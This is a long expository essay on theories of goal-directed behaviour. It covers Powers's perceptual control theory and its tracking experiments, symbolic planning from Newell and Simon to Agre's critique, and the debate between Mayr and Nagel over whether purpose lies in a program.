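In *Restoring Purpose in Behavior* (2013), the neuroscientist Yin finds the same mistake in a textbook account of flies. When a striped cylinder rotates around a fly, the fly turns with it, and the stripes slip across its eyes at a speed equal to the difference between the cylinder's speed and its own. The textbook treats this slip as the error that drives the turning. Yin says the slip is what the fly senses, and the error arises inside its brain, which compares the sensed slip with a reference of zero. With that reference, the slip and the error are the same size, which helps explain how the confusion survived. They would differ only if the fly's reference were some other amount of slip. Yin also holds that Wiener himself put the comparison outside the organism, while Powers mostly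 blames the way people read the diagram.

Powers explains where internal references come from by proposing a hierarchy in which the output of one control system sets the reference of another. At the bottom he places some 600 to 800 small loops in the human body, each of which controls the sensed strain in a tendon. In his theory, the signals that descend to the spinal cord specify how much strain a loop should sense, and the loop contracts the muscle as much as needed to produce that strain. Physiologists have often described these signals instead as commands to contract a muscle. Yin adds that a higher system could not override a lower one by driving the muscle directly, because the lower loop would cancel the extra force as a disturbance. The top of the hierarchy is more speculative. Powers suggests that it rests on inherited references, some for variables as basic as the acidity of the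 blood, but the algebra of a single loop does not support that part of the theory.

Powers's analysis implies that if an organism controls what it senses, a regular relation between a stimulus and a response may reveal little about the organism. For example, a bird with eyes fixed in its head turns its head to follow a bug. If the head follows well, the bug's image hardly moves on the retina. The head turns as far as the bug moves because geometry requires it to if the image is to stay still. An experimenter could mistakenly infer that the bug's movement causes the turn through a precisely calibrated chain of nerves, but such a chain would have almost no input. Powers calls this mistaken inference a behavioural illusion.

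Powers demonstrated this illusion with a handle that moved a cursor on a screen. A computer pushed the cursor up and down at random, and the person held it still by moving the handle against the push. When Powers changed the program so that the handle had more effect near the edges of the screen than at the centre, the relation between push and handle changed to match, but the cursor stayed as steady as before and most people didn't notice the change. The curve relating push to handle therefore described the program rather than the person. Researchers still dispute how many established findings are illusions of this kind. *The power law as behavioral illusion* (Marken and Shaffer, 2018), a reply to critics, argues that the well-known relation between the speed of a movement and the curvature of its path is one of them.

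### The test for a controlled variable

If a controller's output mostly reflects disturbances, watching the output is a poor way to find out what the controller is doing. Powers proposes a test that uses the disturbances instead. The investigator guesses which variable the system is controlling, predicts how a disturbance would change that variable if nothing opposed it, and then applies the disturbance. If the variable changes as predicted, the guess is wrong, but if it barely moves because the system's action cancels the effect, the guess may be right. Finally, the investigator checks that the system senses the variable, for instance by blocking the system's view of it.

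Yin describes a man who gets tired carrying a sofa from a truck into his living room. Tiredness is a reliable result of the carrying, but an observer could test whether it is his purpose by offering to carry the sofa for him. If tiredness were his purpose, he would refuse. He will probably accept, but he will object if the helper starts carrying the sofa back to the truck.

In Powers's own version, four cursors sat side by side on a screen, each moved by its own random disturbance. One handle also moved all four, two in one direction and two in the other. The person chose a cursor and held it still. Because the handle affected every cursor equally, an observer could not tell from watching it which one the person had chosen. To find out, Powers compared how much each cursor varied with how much it would have varied if the handle's movements had been unrelated to the disturbances. The chosen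 cursor varied far less than expected, while the others, over ten-minute runs, varied about as much as expected. Covering the chosen cursor with cardboard made the person lose control of it, but covering the others made no difference.

In another version, the person controlled something less obvious, such as the difference in height between two cursors, which then wandered up and down together. Powers counted 16 features of the display that a person could hold constant with the one handle, though only one at a time. The equipment was the same in every case, so the person must have chosen which feature to control.

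In these experiments, handle position usually correlated above .99 with the disturbance, which the person could not see, and below .1 with the cursor, which the person was watching. An investigator who looked for the cause of behaviour by correlating it with what people see would have dismissed the cursor as irrelevant. Powers estimated a loop gain of at least 30 for practised people. By the formula for the heater, a gain of 30 would let through about one part in 31 of a disturbance, or 3%.

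Changing the link between action and result can serve the same purpose as a disturbance. Yin trained six hungry rats to press a lever for food and raised the average number of presses per pellet from 5 to 10 and then to 20. The rats pressed faster, and the rate at which pellets arrived stayed roughly constant, which suggests that they were controlling the rate of food. Yin argues that theories of reinforcement predict slower pressing, since each press produced less food. The rats could keep the rate constant only within limits, because if each pellet required too many presses, a rat could not press fast enough.

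A system may fail to resist a disturbance because it doesn't control the variable or because the disturbance is too strong or too sudden. Yin's example is a pigeon in a hurricane, which moves much as a rock of the same weight would. A failure therefore counts against a guess about the controlled variable only if the system could have handled the disturbance. The test also cannot separate two variables that always change together. To learn whether a thermostat controls the temperature at its sensor or in the middle of the room, someone has to make the two temperatures differ, for example by heating one spot with a lamp. The same difficulty arises with the torpedo that might be aiming at a ship or at a loud noise.

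Some purposive behaviour doesn't seem to hold anything steady. In *Closed Loop*, Blom, Powers and colleagues (1993) discuss the objection that stabilising control does not fit top performance in sport. A high jumper wants to go as high as possible, by whatever path through the air. One could say that the jumper has a reference height beyond reach and therefore a permanent error. But a jumper who is already using every muscle fully has no effort left to cancel a headwind. The loop gain is then zero, and the test for a controlled variable would find none, although the jumper is plainly trying to do something. The jumper may well control other things on the way, such as the length of the last few strides, but this kind of feedback does not seem to explain the goal of jumping as high as possible.

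### Three models of one person's tracking

*Models and their worlds* (Bourbon and Powers, 1993) compared three explanations of behaviour by turning each into a program that had to predict a person's movements from moment to moment. One participant moved a handle to keep a cursor level with a target that travelled up and down a screen. Each run lasted a minute, and the computer recorded the positions 30 times a second.

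In phase 1 the target moved at a constant speed, taking 2.8 seconds for each trip up or down, and the participant practised until the average error was no more than 3%. In phase 2 each trip took 1.4, 2.8 or 5.6 seconds, in an unpredictable order. Phase 3 kept the changing speeds and added a smooth random disturbance to the cursor, which drifted even when the handle was still. The participant had one attempt at each of phases 2 and 3, with no practice.

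Bourbon and Powers fitted all three models to the data from phase 1 and did not change them afterwards. They generated the models' predictions for the later phases a few minutes before the participant's runs.

The stimulus-response model treats the target as the cause of the movement. A straight line fitted to the data puts the handle at 0.89 times the target's position, minus 0.8. The "cognitive" model represents theories in which the brain learns a plan and issues commands. Bourbon and Powers assumed perfect learning, so this model reproduces the target's movement from phase 1 exactly and continues to do so. The controller senses the distance between cursor and target, compares it with a reference distance, and moves the handle at a speed proportional to the error. The participant had kept the cursor slightly below the target on average, so the reference was −1 unit on a screen 200 units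 high. The best-fitting speed was 8.64 units per second for each unit of error.

The correlations between predicted and actual handle positions were:

| | Stimulus-response | Learned plan | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1: regular target | .977 | .977 | .989 |
| Phase 2: changing speeds | .989 | .230 | .981 |
| Phase 3: changing speeds and disturbed cursor | .296 | .119 | .996 |

Phase 1 does not distinguish the two models, and in phase 2 the stimulus-response model does slightly better than the controller. Phase 3 does distinguish them. Suppose the target is at 10 and the disturbance pushes the cursor up by 30. The stimulus-response model puts the handle at about 8, as it would without the disturbance, and the cursor ends up at 38. The controller keeps moving the handle until the cursor is at 9, one unit below the target, with the handle at −21. The participant behaved much like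 the controller. The cursor's position correlated .940 with the target and only .101 with the disturbance, although the disturbance alone would have determined that position if the handle had stayed still.

Bourbon and Powers argue that treating the gap between cursor and target as the stimulus does not save the stimulus-response model, because the gap depends at every moment on the handle and so is not an independent cause of the handle's movement. They seem right, which makes the result against pure stimulus-response models fairly secure, at least for this task.

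The case against the cognitive model is weaker. This model only replays a pattern, so it was bound to fail as soon as the pattern changed, and we learn little from the .230 in phase 2 except that the new pattern differed from the old one. Few cognitive theorists think that people follow a plan without checking their surroundings. Bourbon and Powers anticipate this objection and reply that a planner could reassess its surroundings from instant to instant, but that this would turn it into a control system and give up the core idea of a motor plan.

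The first half of that reply is convincing, because no model can cancel a random disturbance that it has no information about, so anything that succeeds in phase 3 has to use the cursor's current position. But the second half goes too far. A system could make a plan, check the results and revise the plan, which would combine planning with feedback. If any system with a feedback loop counts as support for control theory, the experiment shows that people need feedback to track a disturbed cursor, but not that they use only feedback. Replaying a recording of last time's movements is also not a fair test of programs that plan towards a goal.

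The experiment also had only one participant. That is less of a weakness than it would be in a survey, because the models had to match thousands of recorded positions, but one person's data cannot show how widely the result holds. *A systematic evaluation of the evidence for perceptual control theory* (2020) reviewed 13 tracking studies with 53 participants in all. It found that such models reproduce the performance of individual people, but listed comparisons with rival models among the work still to be done.

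### A reversed handle

Powers and the psychologist Richard Marken had already found a way to make the simple controller fail. In a 1995 post that now introduces a reprint of the article by Bourbon and Powers, Powers describes an earlier experiment in which the connection between handle and cursor reversed during a run, without a jolt or any other sign. Pushing the handle forward had moved the cursor up, and now it moved the cursor down. For about 0.4 seconds, the person and the model both moved the handle in the direction that used to reduce the error but now increased it, and the cursor ran away faster and faster. Then the person regained control, but the model did not.

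The runaway follows from the algebra. At the speed Bourbon and Powers fitted to their participant, the controller removes about 29% of an error every thirtieth of a second. After a reversal it adds 29% instead, so an error grows about twentyfold in 0.4 seconds. The electrician who crossed a heater's wires caused the same fault. A negative feedback loop works only if its action pushes the variable in the right direction, and nothing in a simple loop can change that direction. Yin notes that if an experimenter made sweating heat the room, people would keep sweating.

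Powers and Marken fixed the model by adding a second loop that detects a runaway and reverses the first loop's action. The new model recovered as the person had. *Levels of Control*, an interactive demonstration, lets users try the task with a mouse and warns that the brief runaway is virtually impossible to avoid.

The repair came after the failure, so it is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been. But the failure was still informative, because people do behave like the simple loop for a few tenths of a second, which would be strange if the loop were only a convenient description. They also have something else that detects when the usual action has stopped working. A goal can remain after the loop that served it fails, just as the patient with a damaged cerebellum still meant to drink.

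### Computed commands and perceptual control

Neuroscientists once argued about whether people use feedback, and now argue about what happens inside the feedback loop. The more common view is that the brain computes motor commands that will bring the body into a desired state. Supporters of perceptual control theory, which Powers founded, think the brain specifies what it should sense and lets feedback loops produce the movements.

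Yin's case against computed commands begins with the Soviet physiologist Nikolai Bernstein, who observed in the 1930s that the same nerve signals do not produce the same movement twice. If a runner's muscles received identical sets of impulses for ten steps, the steps would be clumsy and all different, because the ground, the wind and the state of the body would differ each time. To compute the right signals in advance, the brain would need to know the mass of each part of the limb, the properties of the muscles, the changing leverage at each joint and every disturbance to come. A feedback loop needs none of this information because it senses the result and adjusts its output, just as a thermostat can keep a room warm without a weather forecast.

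This is a good argument against a brain that computes a whole movement and then carries it out without feedback, but current theories of computed commands don't generally describe such a brain. *Hierarchical motor control in mammals and machines* describes a controller that sends commands to the muscles in a closed loop with the body and its surroundings. *Embodied sensorimotor control* sets out optimal control, in which the brain estimates the state of the body and then chooses commands by a rule that keeps some quantity low, such as a mixture of inaccuracy and effort. Many of these theories include a forward model, an internal process that predicts the effect of a command before sensory feedback arrives. Kalidindi and Crevecoeur (2023), in *Human reaching control in dynamic environments*, review evidence that when the forces on a moving arm change, people both learn about the new forces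 and change how strongly they react to disturbances.

All of these are control systems by Bourbon and Powers's definition. Researchers still disagree about whether the loop also needs predictions and cost functions, or only reference values for what the brain senses.

Signals take time to travel from the eye to the hand, and a controller that acts on old readings must either correct slowly or risk oscillation. A forward model would help by letting the brain act on a prediction of the present. People lag behind an unpredictable target by roughly a fifth of a second but follow a regularly repeating one with almost no lag, and many researchers take this as evidence for predictive models. *Sensorimotor delays in tracking may be compensated by negative feedback* offers a simpler explanation. A controller could follow a smoothly repeating target by acting on an extrapolated position slightly ahead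 of the target on its path, and plain position feedback would be enough for an unpredictable target.

Extrapolating a position is already a small prediction, so this explanation partly overlaps with the opposing view. But it requires the brain to represent only where a target is heading, while the opposing view requires it to represent how the limb and the world will respond to a command. The 1993 experiment cannot distinguish between these views, because an optimal controller that used the cursor's current position should also do well in phase 3.

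## Goals as symbols in a program

Someone searching for lost keys needs more than an error signal to decide where to look next. In the 1950s Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote computer programs that could choose the next step in such problems, and they thought people chose in much the same way. Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) held that psychologists explain a behaviour when they produce a program of simple information processes that generates it. Such a program describes one organism in one class of situations and makes exact predictions, such as which mathematical problems in a series the organism will solve and how long each will take.

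In this work, a goal is a structure of symbols in the program's data that describes a wanted state. The program searches for operations that lead to that state.

### Symbols and search

Newell and Simon (1976) set out the general view in their Turing Award lecture. They define a symbol as a physical pattern that can be part of a larger structure, as a word is part of a sentence. A *physical symbol system* is a machine that holds a collection of these structures and can create, copy, alter and destroy them. A structure designates an object if having the structure lets the system affect the object or behave in ways that depend on the object. They proposed that such systems have everything general intelligence requires, and that anything with general intelligence will turn out to be one.

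They also said that to have a problem, a system needs a test that a solution would pass and a way of generating candidates. It solves the problem when it generates a candidate that passes. Generating candidates blindly is usually hopeless. A lock with three dials, each numbered from 0 to 99, has a million combinations. But if each dial clicks at its correct number, a thief needs to try at most 300 positions. Intelligent search depends on finding information that, like the clicks, narrows down the candidates.

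### Fetching a heater

The General Problem Solver, which Newell, Shaw and Simon began in 1957, uses *means-ends analysis*. It compares a description of the current state with a description of the goal state, finds a difference, and picks an operator known to affect differences of that kind. If it cannot yet apply the operator, it sets a subgoal of making the operator applicable.

Suppose a room is at 15 °C and the owner wants it warm. The only heater is in a locked cellar, and the cellar key hangs on a hook in the hall. A program has these operators:

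| Operator | What it needs first | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Run the heater | Heater in the room | Temperature of the room |
| Carry the heater up | Cellar unlocked | Place of the heater |
| Unlock the cellar | Key in hand | State of the cellar door |
| Take the key | Key on its hook | Place of the key |

The program compares "room cold" with "room warm" and finds a difference in temperature. The table connects temperature with running the heater, but that operator requires the heater to be in the room. The program therefore compares the current state with this requirement and finds a difference in the heater's location. Carrying the heater up from the cellar would remove this difference, but the cellar must be unlocked first. Unlocking it requires having the key in hand, and taking the key requires only that it is on its hook, which it is.

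The program can now apply its operators, starting with the last one it selected and working back to the first. It takes the key, unlocks the cellar, carries up the heater and runs it, updating its description of the state at each step until the description includes "room warm".

If the program also had an operator for lighting a fire, it might have tried that first. A fire needs logs, and no operator in the table supplies them, so the subgoal of getting logs would fail. The program would then return to the difference in temperature and try the heater. To do this, it has to record its goals, which goals serve which others, and what it has already tried.

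### What a thermostat cannot aim at

A thermostat whose heater was unplugged would keep its switch closed all night, because the error would persist and closing the switch is its only possible response.

A controller guided only by the temperature also could not take a detour. Fetching the heater means opening the door, which lets in colder air from the hall, and the controller would count this as moving away from the goal. The problem solver can accept a colder room for a few minutes because the difference it is working on at that point is the heater's location, not the temperature.

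Descriptions can also represent things that sensors cannot detect. A symbol structure can combine familiar parts into something that nobody has ever perceived, such as a bridge that an engineer has yet to build. This also explains how the alchemist can search for "a stone that turns lead into gold". She can test whatever comes out of the furnace against that description, even though nothing will pass the test.

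Planning programs in this tradition usually express a goal as a predicate, as Abel and Ho (2026) explain in *The syntax and semantics of goals*. A predicate is a condition that a state of affairs either meets or doesn't, so "the cellar is not open" and "the room is warm" can both be goals. Some later systems add temporal logic, which has operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until", so a goal can also be "keep the cellar locked until the children are in bed, and then warm the room".

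Engineers could build a controller for any one of these goals. Many household thermostats have a conditional goal, since they hold one temperature by day and another by night. The advantage of symbols is that the same machine can accept a new combination without new wiring.

Symbols allow goals that lead to no action. In *Purposiveness of Human Behavior*, Castelfranchi (2022) gives the example of wanting a sunny day, which a person can only wait for. The person represents a state, compares the world with it and is pleased or disappointed, but the goal directs no behaviour. A machine could likewise store the description of a wanted state for years without behaving purposively, so finding the description in its memory would not by itself show that its behaviour is directed at anything.

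### Combining goals

People can combine goals and work out how to pursue them together. In Abel and Ho's example, a runner who wants to run the Boston Marathon and avoid injury still trains, but lengthens the practice runs gradually. People can also combine goals with new knowledge. If the runner learns that stretching prevents injuries, they add it to their routine, although stretching was not part of either goal.

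Behaviours do not combine as easily as goals. Abel and Ho imagine a rat with a large cheese ahead of it and two small ones, a blue and a pink, off to either side. The best path to the large cheese and the blue one bends to one side, and the best path to the large cheese and the pink one bends to the other. Averaging the two paths sends the rat straight to the large cheese, missing both small ones. To get all three, it has to combine the goals first and then find a path for the combined goal.

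This is a strong reason to think that a system with flexible goals must represent them separately from the behaviour that serves them, but a weaker reason to think that the representations must be sentences like those in the heater program. Abel and Ho also treat numerical rewards as a language for goals, and cite work by Tasse and colleagues in which rewards can be combined, under a few assumptions, using "and", "or" and "not".

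Still, numbers have limits as a way of stating goals. In reinforcement learning, which trains systems by reward, a reward function assigns a number to each experience and the system tries to collect the largest total. Imagine a guard who walks through door A and then door B on every round. The guard may open either door with either hand, but must use the same hand for both. Suppose the reward depends only on the door and the hand. Opening A earns *a* with the left hand and *a′* with the right, and opening B earns *b* or *b′*. The totals for a round are:

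- left at both doors: *a* + *b*
- right at both doors: *a′* + *b′*
- left, then right: *a* + *b′*
- right, then left: *a′* + *b*

The two acceptable totals add up to *a* + *a′* + *b* + *b′*, and so do the two unacceptable ones, so no choice of numbers can make both acceptable totals higher than both unacceptable ones. Abel and Ho report a general theorem of this kind, which Abel and other colleagues proved in 2021. A policy is a rule for choosing an action from what a system observes, and the theorem shows that some divisions of policies into good and bad cannot be expressed by any reward that depends only on the latest state. The guard's goal is easy to state in words, and a reward can express it if the reward may also depend on which hand opened the previous door.

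Subgoals can go wrong in a related way. In the General Problem Solver, a subgoal matters only because of the goal above it. But suppose our runner, who hopes to finish the marathon in under four hours, gets a small reward each day for running faster than the day before. If there is no penalty for slowing down, the runner can earn more reward by alternating forever between 50 and 49 minutes than by getting steadily faster until no improvement is left. Abel and Ho explain the remedy, from a 1999 result by Ng and colleagues. The penalty for slowing down must equal the reward for speeding up again, so that repeating the cycle earns nothing.

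### Hammering a nail

While Newell, Shaw and Simon were writing programs, the psychologists Miller, Galanter and Pribram were trying to bring feedback into the theory of behaviour. They published the result as *Plans and the Structure of Behavior* (1960). Its opening chapter, *Images and Plans*, discusses Edwin Guthrie's complaint about his fellow psychologist Edward Tolman, who thought that rats form something like a map of a maze. Guthrie replied that a map may show a rat where the food is but will not make it go there, so Tolman's theory leaves the rat "buried in thought". Miller, Galanter and Pribram accepted that this gap between knowledge and action was real and offered "Plans" to fill it.

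Their basic unit has four phases: test, operate, test, exit. The organism tests whether a condition holds. If it does not, the organism acts to change that and tests again. Once the condition holds, the organism moves on. The psychologists wanted this loop to replace the reflex arc, in which a stimulus sets off a response.

Their best-known example is hammering. A carpenter looks at a nail and hammers if its head sticks up. Hammering contains smaller tests. If the hammer is down, the carpenter lifts it, and if it is up, the carpenter strikes. The carpenter then looks at the nail again and stops when the head is flush with the wood.

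If the nail sticks out 20 mm and each blow drives it in 5 mm, the carpenter stops after four blows. In a harder plank, where each blow drives the nail only 4 mm, the carpenter stops after five. A machine with the instruction "strike four times" would leave the second nail sticking out 4 mm. The carpenter's behavior so far is negative feedback, like a thermostat's, because the carpenter stops when the nail is flush rather than after a set number of blows.

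The change lies in what the arrows in the diagram carry from box to box. The book considers three possibilities, energy, information and control. In a diagram of a thermostat, energy must travel from heater to air and information from sensor to switch. Arrows that carry control instead show the flow of control, which suits a Plan. Agre (1988), in *The Dynamic Structure of Everyday Life*, quotes the book's definition of a Plan as a hierarchical process that can "control the order in which a sequence of operations is to be performed", and its hypothesis that a Plan is essentially the same as a computer program.

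When the arrows show the order of instructions, the arrow from "hammer" to "test nail" means only that the test comes next. The diagram leaves out the blow's physical effect on the nail, which closes the feedback loop, so it would look the same without a nail. For example, a program could store the number 20, subtract 5 for every blow, and exit when the number reaches zero. Its boxes and arrows would be the same as the carpenter's. This program works in soft wood, but in the harder plank it stops after four blows with the nail still 4 mm out, because it tests a number in memory rather than the nail.

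A test-operate-test-exit unit can include a loop through the world, but the diagram does not guarantee one. Miller, Galanter and Pribram did intend such a loop, since the carpenter in their example looks at the nail. Castelfranchi also reads the unit as first comparing a goal with the world, then searching for an action if the two do not match.

The units also run one at a time, so the carpenter does not test the nail while lifting the hammer, whereas every loop in Powers's hierarchy of controllers runs all the time. Hammering also has an exit, which a thermostat lacks. If damp weather later pushes the nail up again, a carpenter who has gone home will not correct it.

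### Differences in memory and differences in the world

The problem solver and the feedback controller both reduce differences, but they compare different things. The problem solver starts with a description *s* of the present state and a description *g* of the wanted one. It chooses an operator *q*, replaces *s* with *q*(*s*), the description listed in its own table as the result, and repeats this until *s* matches *g*. The controller compares its reference *r* with a sensed value *p*, which already includes the effect of the disturbance *d*. The problem solver has no counterpart to *d* while it is working on its descriptions.

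Suppose someone took the cellar key this morning. The program's description still has the key on its hook, so the program finds the same four steps and ends with the description "room warm". It has removed every difference it could detect, but the room is still at 15 °C. A thermostat with a working sensor could not make this mistake, but it also could not have included the key in a plan.

For some tasks, the distinction between a description and the thing it describes hardly matters. Newell, Shaw and Simon often gave their programs problems in logic, where the task was to turn one formula into another by permitted steps. In these problems the descriptions are the subject matter, which doesn't change unless the program changes it. The distinction matters when the descriptions are supposed to represent something else that can change independently of the program.

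A machine can have both a goal described in symbols and a feedback loop through the world. It can search among descriptions for a plan, carry out a step, sense the result and correct the description before it continues, as language-model agents do when they run a command and read the output.

### Agre's objection to executing plans

Philip Agre's AI classes taught that people act by making plans and then executing them. In his thesis, he argued that everyday life is mostly routine and that people get through it by improvising, which means continually deciding afresh what to do now. They do use plans, but as one resource among others. A plan in this ordinary sense does not specify a person's actions the way a program specifies a computer's.

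*What are plans for?* (Agre and Chapman, 1988) argues against treating plans as programs. Chapman had proved that constructing such plans is computationally very hard, and that it gets harder as the descriptions of actions become more realistic. A simple machine that executes plans also needs every detail spelled out in advance. Worse, the world changes while the machine works. Someone going to the kitchen for a pen may find the door closed, or may notice a pen on a desk just outside. A machine following a rigid plan will probably get stuck at the closed door, and it will go past the pen on the desk and into the kitchen.

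Agre and Chapman's program, Pengi, played a video game in which a penguin kills bees by kicking blocks of ice at them. In one position no block is in line with the bee, so the penguin has to kick one block against another to make it stop in the right place, walk round it, and kick it again. A planner could set this out in four steps, but it would have to keep checking a long list of conditions while the bee moved. Pengi worked out its next move from what it could currently see, without storing a sequence of steps, and picked out objects by their role in what it was doing, such as "the bee I am chasing". Agre and Chapman insist that this still involved ideas about what might happen next.

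Defenders of planning answered that a machine could monitor its plan and make a new one when the old one fails. If the hook in the hall is empty, the machine records that the key has gone, compares its descriptions again and perhaps asks a neighbour for the spare. Agre and Chapman knew of such systems but likened the approach to driving without changing direction until the car hits something, because the planner replans only after a failure and misses opportunities.

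That criticism is fair for a machine that replans only when it is stuck. It does not apply to one that reconsiders its plan after every step, provided that the machine has enough computing power and its sensors detect the pen on the desk. But such a machine is close to what Agre recommended, so the two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. Miller, Galanter and Pribram had also been less rigid than their successors. In *Images and Plans*, a person brushing their teeth decides to answer some letters after lunch, and works out the details only when the time comes.

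Agre's argument considerably weakens the idea that purposive behaviour consists of running through a stored sequence, but it does less to weaken the idea that an agent represents its goals. "The bee I am chasing" already refers to something the agent is trying to do, and without some such aim Pengi would have had no basis for choosing one kick over another.

### Cisek and the meaning of symbols

Agre and Chapman raised another difficulty that replanning does not solve. A program may contain the instruction to put block A on block B, but something has to connect "A" with a particular block. This would be simple if every object carried a bar code, but finding the right suitcase at an airport or the right car in a car park can take most of the effort.

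The *symbol grounding problem* in philosophy and cognitive science is the more general question of how a symbol in a machine can mean anything to the machine itself. If someone replaced "key" with "X1" and "cellar" with "X2" throughout the heater program, it would go through exactly the same steps. We know that "key" refers to a key, but the steps don't depend on that.

The neuroscientist Paul Cisek thinks we created this mystery ourselves. In *Beyond the computer metaphor* (1999), he argues that people who describe behaviour as the computation of a response to a stimulus look only at what happens between the senses and the muscles, and leave out the other half of the loop, in which an action changes what the organism perceives next. Cisek holds that behaviour is a control process, in which organisms act to affect their perceptions. If we include the missing half, he argues, we can explain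 naturally how internal states, and even symbols, have meaning for an organism, and how its needs move it to act.

A supporter of Newell and Simon can reply that their definition already requires a connection to the world, since a structure designates an object only if it lets the system affect that object or behave in ways that depend on it. By this standard, "key" designates nothing in a program that has no camera or arm, but it designates the key when the program runs in a robot that can find the key, pick it up and notice when it is missing. This reply concedes much of Cisek's point, because the robot mainly adds the closed loop. The concession seems right, since it keeps symbols in the account and specifies what else they need.

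Cisek's proposal has trouble explaining goals that are far from any present perception. No feedback loop connects the alchemist to the philosopher's stone, or anyone to a bridge that does not exist yet. The obvious answer is that "stone", "lead" and "gold" get their meanings from dealings with real things, and that the description of the philosopher's stone gets its meaning from those words. But its meaning then also depends on how the symbols combine, which control alone does not explain. Needs are a separate matter, since a machine can have a closed loop without them, as Jonas said of the torpedo.

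Even a simple feedback loop may not settle what one of its states represents. The reading of a thermostat beside a lamp tracks the temperature at the sensor and, less closely, the temperature of the room. One can say that the reading represents the temperature at the sensor, because that is what the loop controls. The owner takes it to represent the temperature of the room. The machine itself could misrepresent the room's temperature only if it had some way to tell the two temperatures apart, such as a second sensor on the far wall.

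## Does purpose lie in the program?

A microchip thermostat contains a program, and its purpose might lie there. The best-known version of this idea comes from the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr, who was thinking more of living things, such as birds and embryos, than of machines. He held that a process is goal-directed because a program operates in it, and that feedback only makes reaching the goal more precise. If he was right, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow mistook something that helps a process reach its goal for what makes the process goal-directed.

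### Mayr's definition and his reasons

In the mid-twentieth century, many biologists avoided mentioning goals. They would say that a turtle came ashore and laid its eggs, but not that it came ashore to lay them. As *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* recounts, Colin Pittendrigh proposed the word "teleonomic" in 1958 so that biologists could describe behaviour as goal-directed without implying that the goal had caused it.

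Mayr thought Pittendrigh had left the word *teleonomic* too vague. In *The Idea of Teleology*, Mayr (1992) calls a process teleonomic if it "owes its goal-directedness to the operation of a program". He contrasts such processes with *teleomatic* ones, which reach an end point simply because of natural laws. For example, hot iron cools to the temperature of its surroundings, and a falling stone stops when it hits the ground. Mayr denies that these processes have a goal, because it makes no sense to ask what they are for.

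Mayr defines a program as "coded or prearranged information" that controls a process and leads it towards a goal. It contains a blueprint of the goal and instructions for using the blueprint. This definition covers much more than computer programs. Mayr calls a program closed if it lies wholly in an animal's DNA, as he believed was true of most instinctive behaviour in insects. An open program has gaps that experience fills. A gosling inherits a tendency to follow its parent but has to learn which object to treat as the parent. Other programs lie in the body outside the genes. When a turkey cock displays to a hen, circuits in its nervous system direct the movements. The genes directed the building of those circuits but do not directly control the display.

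This theory removes the old worry about causes that lie in the future. A program is a material thing that exists before the process begins, so the goal that explains a salmon's journey is already inside the salmon when it sets off. The salmon may swim towards the stream where it hatched even if the stream has since dried up. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, counts this kind of case against any definition based on feedback alone. Mayr's theory can also handle the striking snake, which was awkward for the 1943 proposal, because a program can direct a strike without any correction along the way.

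Mayr knew that feedback is common in living things. A developing embryo constantly meets disturbances, and corrective mechanisms keep it on course. But he thought these mechanisms only help a process reach its goal more precisely. The characteristic feature of goal-seeking, in his view, is a mechanism that starts it.

Feedback often contributes more than "precision". Suppose a wood thrush has to fly 3,000 km due south at 50 km/h while a steady wind pushes it east at 10 km/h. If it keeps heading south for the expected 60 hours, it lands 600 km east of its destination, perhaps in the sea. A thrush that senses its drift and corrects for it will arrive. Mayr is right that the correction does not explain why the bird set off in autumn, but many things start a process without directing it at anything, as a switch starts a fan.

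### Nagel's objections

The American philosopher Ernest Nagel attacked an earlier version of Mayr's theory in his 1977 Dewey Lectures. According to *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures* (Suppes, 2012), Nagel argued that control by a program is not enough to make a process goal-directed, and gave the knee jerk as a counterexample. When a doctor taps the tendon below the kneecap, the leg kicks because of an existing arrangement of nerves, which seems to be a program by Mayr's standard. But the kick lacks persistence, meaning that it does not keep heading for an outcome when something gets in the way. If the doctor holds the leg down, the reflex does not raise the foot another way.

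Mayr replied that some reflexes are goal-directed. The eyelid closes when something threatens the eye, and this protects it. The knee jerk, he suggested, may be an irrelevant property of certain nerves, just as the sound of the heart is irrelevant to its pumping. But here Mayr is sorting reflexes by whether they are useful. Both reflexes depend on nerves that were already in place, so, as Nagel argued, control by a program cannot distinguish them.

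The knee jerk is an imperfect example for either side. The tap briefly stretches the thigh muscle, and the muscle contracts against the stretch, as it also does when a standing person's knee begins to buckle. The kick looks pointless because the tap gives a feedback loop a misleading signal, much as heat from a nearby lamp misleads a thermostat. The heater with a timer is a better example for Nagel's case. Pins on a dial determine when it starts and stops, and it doesn't adjust when an open window cools the room.

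Mayr could answer that the timer has no program in his sense, because its pins contain no blueprint of a warm room. That would save his definition but make it circular, because the program was supposed to explain what makes a process goal-directed, and now nothing would count as a program unless it already had a goal. The answer would also exclude many ordinary computer programs, although Mayr insists that the biologist's notion of a program is strictly equivalent to the information theorist's.

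Nagel also doubted that anyone could draw a clear line between teleomatic and teleonomic processes. Mayr excluded the cooling iron because its behaviour is automatic. But a clock is automatic too, since its spring unwinds and its wheels turn by ordinary mechanics. According to Okasha, Nagel complained that a consistent rule would also exclude the clock, which Mayr wanted to include. Nagel raised a similar problem about radioactive decay, which is that uranium would have a program for decaying if a predictable outcome were enough for a program.

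Mayr answered that prediction is not the test. Every lump of uranium decays by the same laws, whereas programs are highly specific and often unique. He added that anyone who thinks a stone is programmed to fall would also have to say that a stone that falls and kills somebody in the mountains was programmed to kill.

Mayr was right to reject prediction as the test, but specificity does not work either, because a factory can put the same program into a million thermostats, while the bed of a mountain river is unique. The river bed is also material, exists before the rain falls, and guides the water to the sea. Mayr would surely say that a river bed contains no code or instructions, and that seems correct. But then the distinction depends on what counts as a code, which he does not explain.

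"Prearranged" is no clearer, as Mayr's own example of loaded dice shows. In 1974 he suggested that such dice could count as teleonomic because someone has fixed them to give a wanted result. But a weighted die comes to rest under gravity just as a stone with one heavy side does, and the only relevant difference is that someone wanted the die to land a certain way. By 1992 Mayr had decided that human artefacts are "only analogs" of goal-directed organisms.

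That makes sense for dice, which contain no program. It is harder to justify for a thermostat with a chip because, according to the same article, a program's origin is irrelevant to its definition. Mayr had earlier treated computers more generously, writing that an individual's action, so far as it rests on the genetic code, is "no more nor less purposive" than the actions of a suitably programmed computer (passage reproduced in *Darwin-L Message Log 1:153*, 1993).

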